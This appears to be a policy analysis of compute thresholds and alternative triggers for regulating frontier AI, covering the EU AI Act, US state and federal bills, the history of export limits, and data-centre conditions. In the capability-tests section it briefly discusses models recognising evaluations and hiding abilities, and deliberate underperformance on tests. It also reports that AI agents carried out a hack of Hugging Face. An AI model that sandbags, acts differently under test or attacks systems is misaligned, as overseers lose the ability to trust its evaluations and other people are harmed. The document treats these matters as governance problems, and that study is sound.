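The forecast for 10^25 seems accurate so far. The 33 models Epoch AI counted appeared over about 27 months, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. If developers had continued at that average pace for the next 18 months, the total would now be about 55, just inside the forecast range. The actual pace has probably been faster, and Epoch AI counts only models that developers have disclosed.

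The forecast for 10^26 is harder to judge. Epoch AI separately projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But Anthropic now says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26, suggesting that at least one leading developer has crossed the threshold less often than the trend implied. Both projections extend patterns that formed largely before reasoning models, when better models usually needed bigger training runs. The true number may well be near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

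Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the largest training run. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch about 15 models a year, a roughly stable number. A factor of about three would catch seven, and a factor of about 30 would catch 21 or 22. These figures are all medians with wide uncertainty.

The middle version fits the recommendation by Erben and colleagues that regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but it requires someone to know the size of the largest run. In early 2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 if that run was Grok-3, or 4 × 10^26 if it was GPT-4.5 on the higher estimate. A developer planning a run of 10^26 could not have told whether the rule applied unless a regulator had collected every company's figures and announced the threshold in advance.

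### Anthropic's draft bill and Sacks's objection

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, as a proposal mainly for the US federal government. A developer would have duties only if it met both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

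The company then wrote a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico revealed it on 16 October. A spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

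David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the bill's compute threshold almost immediately. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

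Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models are at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Small firms and independent developers would therefore, he argues, face compliance costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb.

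#### Would it catch start-ups?

The framework's size condition answers most of this objection if the bill keeps it, as both of Anthropic's descriptions suggest. A start-up that has raised $200 million and spends $30 million of it to train a model with 10^25 operations would have no duties until its AI revenue passed $500 million or its yearly research spending passed $1 billion. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu all have models on Epoch AI's list, but their revenues were far below $500 million when they released those models, and probably none of them spent $1 billion a year on research. An independent developer would be far below both figures.

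The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* concludes that the conditions catch Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. That list looks too short. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold compute and spends many billions on AI. Nvidia also meets both conditions, because training one of its Nemotron models took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. ByteDance probably meets them too, if the law reaches foreign developers. But all three are among the world's largest technology companies, so adding them doesn't help Sacks's case.

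Sacks has a stronger case with the word "eventually". The $500 million figure would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, and successful start-ups now reach that revenue within a few years. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and uses computing at Colossus 2, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. A company like that would be covered as soon as it trained a model above 10^25, and would then have the same duties as Google with a small fraction of the staff.

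The framework also doesn't cover what happens when a company adapts someone else's model. For example, it is unclear whether a software firm with $600 million in AI revenue would count as developing a model above the threshold if it fine-tuned a downloadable model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, it normally would not. Without a similar rule, many established software companies could be unsure whether the bill applies to them, and this is the most plausible way for it to reach companies across Silicon Valley.

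How fast it spread would depend on whether officials could update the conditions. The framework calls for a government agency to review them at least once a year. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the leaked draft "remarkably rigid" because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. If the draft fixes the compute and revenue figures just as firmly, only Congress could correct them, and Sacks's prediction becomes much more likely.

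#### Is the frontier at 10^27?

Sacks may be right about the largest models, but there is little public evidence that leading models in general take 10^27 operations to train. The highest estimate on Epoch AI's list is 4.6 × 10^26, and most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26.

A threshold of 10^27 would therefore exempt those Claude models. It would also exempt start-ups, because reaching it would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $3.3 billion at the prices estimated earlier. But the size condition already exempts nearly all start-ups without also exempting some of the most capable models in the world.

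The objection is stronger against the European threshold, which applies to companies of any size. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Mistral narrowly crossed 10^25 with a model it released in February 2024, less than a year after its founding. A small European developer that crosses the threshold today faces the same duties as Google unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

Most of Anthropic's other critics thought the draft was too weak rather than too broad. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports complaints that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company's promise to change it. Cimino's reply covered state law, the power to block models, how much harm would justify blocking one, and updates. Cimino did not list the level of the compute threshold among the main criticisms, so a revised bill may well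 keep it at 10^25.

### Who can change the numbers?

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | No |
| EU, 10^23 | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | No |
| California, 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | No |
| New York, 10^26 | The legislature | No; the Act takes effect in January 2027 |
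| South Korea, 10^26 | The government, by amending a decree | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, 10^26 | A Commerce Department official, upwards only | Not law |

The AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either body can extend to six. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold because they make a model of a given size more capable, while cheaper hardware can justify raising it because a larger number of ordinary developers can then reach it.

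California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. They also raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Letting only the legislature change the definitions keeps an important decision with elected politicians, but even an obvious correction needs a new law.

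New York's Act gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is to publish annual reports. The office has not yet had a chance to review anything.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have required an under secretary to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Any change would have taken effect at least 180 days after publication. The official was to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of advances in algorithms. But the bill allowed the official only to raise thresholds. If better algorithms had made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official could have said so in the review but could not have lowered the compute threshold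 to cover it.

### The export limits that kept rising

American officials had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they restricted computer exports to keep fast machines away from foreign weapons programmes. They based the restrictions on "composite theoretical performance", which they calculated from a computer's design instead of testing it, and measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government classed a computer as a supercomputer above 195 MTOPS in the early 1990s, and above 1,500 from 1994.

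From 1996 the rules divided countries into four tiers. The White House announced speed limits for Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan, and exporters needed a licence to sell anything faster.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
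| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In a little over six years, the civilian limit rose 27-fold and the military limit 95-fold. Congress had tried to slow such changes with a 1997 law that made exporters notify the government before selling a Tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that figure only after explaining why to Congress and waiting 180 days. Desktop computers passed 2,000 MTOPS within two years, and in 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

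The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective. The limits applied to single machines, so a buyer could exceed them by linking many slower, unrestricted computers into a cluster. In August 2002 the GAO criticised the latest increase in the limits because the president's report to Congress had not properly analysed what countries of concern could do with the faster machines.

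In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a new measure, "adjusted peak performance", and set the initial limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. The formula counted only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long and weighted processor types differently. A single H100 would exceed that initial limit many times over.

This history supports Sacks's general point that a fixed number soon covers ordinary products. It also shows that repeatedly raising the number doesn't help if the measure no longer fits how people compute. Clusters made a limit on single machines ineffective, much as distillation and longer reasoning now weaken a limit on training runs.

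But MTOPS measured a machine's speed, while the AI thresholds measure the total computation used to train one model. The rules also have different purposes. An export limit fails once foreign buyers can get an equally fast computer elsewhere, and officials raised the limits largely because they could no longer enforce them. A duty to test a model can still be useful when a hundred companies have similar models, because each company can test its own.

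The biggest difference is that a fixed amount of computing now produces better AI models over time, whereas a 2,000-MTOPS computer was no more powerful in 2002 than in 1996, apart from improvements in its software. A developer with 2 × 10^25 operations can build a far better model today than OpenAI could with the same amount in 2023. If officials raise the AI thresholds just to keep the number of covered developers constant, they will exempt models more capable than the ones that first worried lawmakers.

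## What could replace or supplement a compute threshold?

Instead of training compute, lawmakers could look at how much a developer spends or earns, what its models can do, how many people use them, or what officials conclude from a list of criteria. A good trigger would be known before training, be easy to verify, be closely tied to danger, and burden only companies that can bear it. None of these meets all four conditions. Research spending is probably the best way to decide which companies a law covers, while capability tests are better for deciding what those companies must do.

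| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it track danger? | Who bears the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly well, from records of processor use | Loosely | Anyone who does a large run |
| Research spending | Yes | Mostly, from company accounts | Loosely | The richest developers |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Poorly | Companies with successful products |
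| Capability tests | No | Only with access to the model | Best of the six | Developers of capable models, and whoever tests them |
| Number of users | No | Yes, unless people can download the model | Only for harms that grow with use | Popular services |
| Officials' discretion | Partly | Depends on the evidence they publish | Well, if officials are competent | Whoever officials choose |

### Research spending

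An entity-based threshold depends on the developer instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because the test includes planned spending, a company would know before it started training that it was covered. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

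Proponents of a spending test argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models do. Five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and a legislator who isn't an engineer can follow their budgets more easily than their training methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, but a spending test would still have covered OpenAI.

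Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, or pair a very capable model that contains little information about pathogens with a weaker one that contains a lot. Rules for companies can cover all of these cases, and they don't require a definition of a "new" model, which is difficult to write when developers constantly fine-tune and combine old ones. A company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found.

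These are good arguments for company-wide duties, but such duties don't require a spending test. As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a law could use a compute threshold to identify a company and then regulate all of its risky activities.

Disputes over accounting seem a more likely problem for a $1 billion spending threshold than developers dividing their spending between subsidiaries to stay below it. A developer that owns its processors has to decide how much of the purchase price to count each year, while one that rents them has a clear bill. Dividing spending between subsidiaries would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier, and banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one.

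The more serious objection is that a spending test misses dangerous models from smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, regulating a few rich companies wouldn't be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they argue the leading companies would still need special rules.

### Revenue

California and New York impose heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Accountants already audit revenue, and the test protects start-ups. But a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. California's legislators recognised part of this problem in SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

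A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use several indicators of a developer's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 staff working on AI. To be covered, the developer would also have to control AI systems with frontier capabilities. Counting money raised would help cover a rich laboratory with no sales. Valuation is a worse test, because a private company's valuation can double in one funding round without any change in its models.

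### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators can already classify a model as posing systemic risk based on "indicators and benchmarks", whatever its training compute. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) has published six studies by outside experts to help regulators apply the Act.

One of them, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out a method:

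1. Testers run the model on up to six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, repairing real software and machine-learning engineering. A model that does badly on an early one can skip the rest.
2. They combine the scores using weights from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences between models. In earlier research, three patterns accounted for 97% of the variation.
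3. They compare the result with the score of a reference model. A model that does at least as well has "high-impact capabilities".

The study demonstrates the method on more than 30 models, using four of the benchmarks and GPT-4o as the reference. It recommends updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. These updates would be essential because OpenAI's o1 far outperformed GPT-4o in 2024, and a fixed reference would by now include many models far from the frontier.

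The method is a practical way to rank models by general ability, but it doesn't measure danger. A high score in mathematics is weak evidence of whether a model can help make a pathogen. The score may not be legally sufficient either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act requires evidence of systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities. Another study in the Joint Research Centre collection recommends expensive safety tests only for models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses, but finds that safety benchmarks are still in development.

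Capability tests are also the hardest trigger to write into law. A developer can test a finished model only after training, by which time someone could have stolen it or staff could be using it. Testing during training helps, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while they are still changing.

The result also depends on how testers prompt the model and what tools they give it. If a law set the line at 80% on the AIME mathematics contest, DeepSeek's R1-Zero would fall below it if graded on one answer per question and above it if graded on the most common of 64 answers. Legislators would therefore have to specify the tools, the time and the number of attempts, and users might later find a better setup than the official one.

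A model may also hide an ability or act more safely than usual if it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that Gemini changed its behaviour when it recognised a test.

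Developers may also aim for a low score, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose safeguards against deliberate underperformance and suggest that some benchmarks could be private. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings extra duties, developers will be tempted not to look for it. The solution is to decide who has to test using something else, such as spending or compute.

#### Who should do the testing?

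Developers know their models best but have an obvious conflict of interest. Governments are more independent, but they need access, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Outside testers can struggle to fund their work and to stay independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research group METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate July's hack of Hugging Face, and that OpenAI, whose agents carried out the hack, paid for them. California lawmakers have passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

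Congress is considering both independent and government evaluation. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing. Developers would probably find government testers harder to influence, as long as Congress paid for enough of them.

### Number of users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a model's users. It defines reach as the number of people who interact with the model directly, for example through a chatbot or an image generator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Wide use alone can make a fairly ordinary model a danger to society. If a model gives biased advice in one answer out of a thousand, and people ask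 it for advice 100 million times a day, it gives biased advice 100,000 times a day.

A threshold based on user numbers has a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company can count the users of a model it runs on its own servers, but only after release. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people have downloaded.

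The number of users a model has is a poor measure of its risk of the worst misuse, because a terrorist group needs only one account. A user threshold would work better as a supplement to a compute threshold than as a replacement, with separate duties such as checking for bias and planning for outages.

### Discretion and Annex XIII

Officials can also decide case by case. Annex XIII of the AI Act tells the Commission what to consider when it decides whether a model is equivalent to one with high-impact capabilities:

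- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the results of capability tests, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

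This flexibility could be useful for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk, since such models could make biological weapons easier to develop. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the Act is ambiguous about whether a biology model can be one, so the Commission may not be able to designate ESM3.

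Annex XIII doesn't say how much weight each criterion should have, so a developer planning a model below 10^25 can't be certain that the Commission will leave it alone. But the developer knows what officials will look at and can argue about the evidence. That is considerably better than current American practice, in which, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the administration blocks releases "based on unspecified criteria".

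### Combined tests and SB 27

California may soon combine a spending test with a compute threshold. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would slow the largest developers as well as require them to report.

According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), SB 27 applies to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending condition exempts start-ups, and the compute condition exempts companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models.

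From 1 April 2027, the bill would let a covered developer use only a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research. The developer would also have to wait for a set period after finishing a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP before using it to speed up that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry that developers could avoid the wait by using models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If the wait were six months, a developer could still use a new model below the threshold immediately. The wait would achieve little if that model was better than the large models from six months earlier. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for this to happen. Estimates from older models put the improvement at threefold a year. At that rate,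 a new model trained with 10^25 operations would only match a six-month-old model trained with about 1.7 × 10^25. Their concern therefore depends on progress having sped up, as some of this year's evidence suggests it has.

Their analysis also describes the spending condition in two ways. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on frontier research, but only $800 million of it on models above 10^25. The developer is covered if all frontier research counts, but not if only work on the larger models does. Under the narrower reading, developers could escape the cap by moving money to smaller models. They could also leave some research to start-ups, which could use the big developers' models without waiting.

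Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, worries about limiting research to a fraction of compute. One drawback is that such a cap rises with a company's size. Under a 25% cap, a developer with a million processors could use 250,000 for research, and buying a million more would raise its limit to 500,000.

A companion bill, AB 1, would keep the structure of SB 53 but lower its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside companies. Neither AB 1 nor the bill it accompanies is law, and the legislature begins serious work on them in January.

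### Three invented developers

Three invented cases show how much depends on whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or".

- **The giant laboratory** spends $5 billion a year on research. Its methods are so efficient that its best model took only 8 × 10^24 operations, and it has never trained a larger one.
- **The start-up** spends $60 million a year, half of it on a single run of 2 × 10^25 operations.
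- **The fine-tuning firm** spends $20 million a year. It downloads a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22, which removes most of its safeguards.

| Developer | Model above 10^25 | Research above $1 billion | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant laboratory | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Start-up | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Fine-tuning firm | Missed, unless the original training counts | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the original training counts |

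A law that requires both conditions covers none of the three. Leaving out the giant laboratory is the most serious failure, because it may have the most capable model in the world. This isn't yet a problem for SB 27, since the leading laboratories have all trained models above 10^25, but it could become one as methods improve.

A law that applies when either condition is met would cover both the laboratory and the start-up, but the two should not have the same duties. Lawmakers could require both to notify the government and test their models, and impose audits and research limits only on developers above the spending line.

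The fine-tuning firm is much harder to catch. At the prices estimated earlier, its extra training would cost $8,000 to $32,000. Even SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Counting the original model's training toward the threshold would catch this firm, but also thousands of harmless firms that adapt the same model to answer customers' emails. Officials could act against the firm individually if they found out about it, but requiring the original developer to test what fine-tuning can unlock before it publishes the weights would be more reliable.

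### Could a law cover inference compute?

Neither these triggers nor the existing compute thresholds directly measure the compute used to run a model, although using more of it can make the same model more capable.

A rule based on inference compute would first have to define what to count. Counting all the inference a model does would mostly measure its popularity. If a long answer takes 10^15 operations, a chatbot that gives 500 million of them a day will use 10^25 operations in 20 days. A hacker who makes 10,000 attempts to find a software flaw, each using as much compute as a long answer, will use only 10^19. Counting each customer's compute would be more informative, but it would also include scientists and film studios, and a hacker could divide the work among several accounts.

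Companies that run models would therefore have to identify their customers, record how much compute each one used and perhaps share those records with competitors. Cloud companies could do some of this with identity checks like those banks use. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But none was adequate against a capable state running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model.

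Privacy is a bigger obstacle for an inference threshold than for a training threshold. A regulator can check the size of a training run without learning anything about a company's customers, but distinguishing a hacker from a scientist may require reading what they ask. People can also run downloaded models on their own computers, where no company keeps records. No law has an inference threshold, probably because of these problems and because lawmakers set the first thresholds before reasoning models appeared.

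SB 27 would avoid most of them by covering only developers' own research. Its cap includes the compute they use to run AI agents for that research, so it would limit one kind of inference without monitoring customers. Compliance could still be difficult to verify. Lifland and colleagues note that the bill lets each developer choose how to measure its compute and doesn't require independent checks of the figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap is due to start.

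## Should power and protected status come with safety conditions?

A government that gives a data centre land, electricity or protection can ask for something in return. In January 2025 the United States decided to make developers on federal land guard their models against theft and let officials test them, but it dropped both conditions six months later. There is a good case for restoring them, mainly because they would let officials check what developers report. But a developer can avoid the conditions by building on private land, so they couldn't replace laws on models.

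### Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the defence and energy secretaries each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers", meaning facilities that could train a model roughly matching the best of its time. The target was full operation by the end of 2027.

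President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order still offers federal land, but without most of the conditions.

| Subject | Order 14141 | Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Security standards for the whole site, including model weights | No condition |
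| Testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to evaluate models for serious risks | No condition |
| Investors | Reports on who finances the site and its models; officials may exclude some investors | No condition |
| Electricity | New clean power that matches the site's use hour by hour | No condition |
| Small firms | A plan to offer spare computing to start-ups | No condition |
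| Cost | Developer pays for everything, including a market rent | Federal loans, grants or tax incentives possible |

The testing condition covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, regardless of how much compute it took to train. It would therefore have covered a small model distilled from a larger one, which most compute thresholds would miss. Applicants also had to describe the training they planned to do there, which would have given officials early notice of large runs.

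The condition was weaker than a licence, because the agreement only had to "facilitate" research and evaluations and gave nobody the power to block a release. The secretaries did not have to impose the terms unless they had the legal authority and thought the terms served national security or the public interest. Trump revoked the order before construction was due to start, so there is no evidence of how well the conditions would have worked.

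### What federal sites ask for now

The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and invited bids for four of them. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, required bidders to be American companies under majority American ownership and control. The department would check for foreign influence throughout the lease and could end the lease over a serious risk that it couldn't reduce. Tenants would have to post a bond to cover the cost of removing their buildings and let officials enter at reasonable times.

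In choosing a winner, the department gave more weight to the government's financial return and the bidder's finances together than to everything else combined. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* reports that bids would also be judged on technical readiness and permitting plans.

These terms mostly protect the government as a landlord, but some could also support safety conditions. For example, the tenant may not sublet without written approval, which the department can refuse "for any justifiable reason". The department could therefore turn away an AI company that wouldn't let officials test its models. This might not work if the company rented computing time instead of space, because it might not count as a subtenant.

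Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department had turned from Oak Ridge to Kentucky and Ohio and was not accepting the Oak Ridge proposals it had requested.

The Kentucky project is a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah that will cost private investors more than $100 billion and should be finished in 2031. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), covers power supply, electricity bills and jobs, but doesn't mention AI safety. The energy company NextEra plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas generation there. Under Order 14141, gas would have counted as clean only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

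The government has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River in South Carolina. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the site, says any agreement will be subject to "safety and security evaluations" but doesn't specify whether these would cover AI models (NNSA, 2026). Since this is a nuclear site, they may only concern the buildings and the people who work there.

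Data centres on Energy Department land may also qualify for the defence designation that protects their power supply in a declared emergency. The government could then be giving a developer both land and this protection, which strengthens the case for asking for something in return.

### Special compute zones

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a larger bargain. The government would create "special compute zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, where it would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would have to protect their models against the most capable attackers, such as Chinese state hackers.

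IFP argues that companies spend too little on security because they are racing each other. A company that slows down to protect its models may fall behind a competitor that doesn't, even though everyone would be safer if both slowed down. Quick access to electricity could make up for the delay.

Judging by IFP's own figures, this could be a powerful incentive. IFP estimated that a data centre costs about $45,000 per H100 chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity costs about $550 per chip a year. Leaving a chip idle for a month therefore wastes about $940, so a developer that has already bought its chips would gain more from opening a month earlier than from a year of free electricity.

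Companies in the zones would have to meet existing standards, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the highest FedRAMP level for cloud services. IFP acknowledges that these standards would not be enough. It also wants intelligence agencies to advise data centre operators, government teams to test the sites by attacking them, and officials to help screen staff and protect chip shipments.

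IFP criticised Order 14141 for its weak security rules, its lack of a full plan for faster permits, and its clean-power requirement. Trump could have dropped that requirement, which was probably the hardest for developers to meet quickly, and kept the rules on security and testing.

The zones would do more to prevent theft than to prevent other harms. A well-guarded developer could still release a dangerous model, so a government worried about misuse would need to add a testing condition like the one in Order 14141. *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also supports AI sites on federal land. It recommends that the Energy Department share its data and computing with private companies, but proposes no safety conditions.

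Britain and Ireland also attach conditions to their help, but the main ones concern electricity. The EU has less need for safety conditions on sites because the AI Act applies to models wherever developers train them. Britain has no equivalent law, so ministers could use its AI Growth Zones to get testing commitments that are currently voluntary.

### Reporting clusters and customers

A government can also require reports on large computing facilities without offering anything in return. Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, did this for clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network test separated clusters that could work on one large job from buildings of unrelated servers.

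The reporting limit for computing speed was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. The five largest AI sites all exceed it several times over. But a cluster of 11,000 H100s, which could train a model well above the European threshold in three months, would have reached only about a ninth of the limit.

Some proposals would have governments keep a register of AI chips and their locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed plans for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports on how much computing each owner uses, and only two include identity checks by computing providers.

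For these checks, a cloud company would find out who its customer is, who owns the customer and what the computing is for. Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still divide its work between providers, so the providers would need to compare records.

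### What can these records show about a training run?

Europe, the United States and Britain all rely on developers to report their own compute, and none has an independent technical way to check the figures. The European Commission can demand documents, but the documents come from the developer. Records from a cloud company or a landlord would give officials something to compare those documents with.

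Suppose a developer reports a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold, but its cloud provider's bills show that it used 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, those chips would have performed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the reported figure.

This would give officials good reason to ask for the training logs, but it wouldn't prove that the developer lied. The developer may have spent half the time on experiments, which the European count leaves out, or on running models for customers.

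A compute provider's bills can sometimes prove that a developer stayed below a threshold. An H100 can perform at most about 7 × 10^18 operations an hour in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer that used a million H100-hours can't have reached 10^25 operations unless it had other chips. To rule that out, officials would need a register or reports from other providers.

Electricity records are less precise because weather simulations and other scientific work also use a lot of power. Software has distinguished AI training from other jobs with 95% accuracy in tests, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Even without deception, 95% may not be good enough. If one job in a hundred is AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job, about five out of six alarms will be false.

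Auditors could check a run more directly by repeating part of it and comparing the results with the developer's records. Three of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this check, and four include cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained. Chips could also count their own operations, but by one estimate this feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to be useful.

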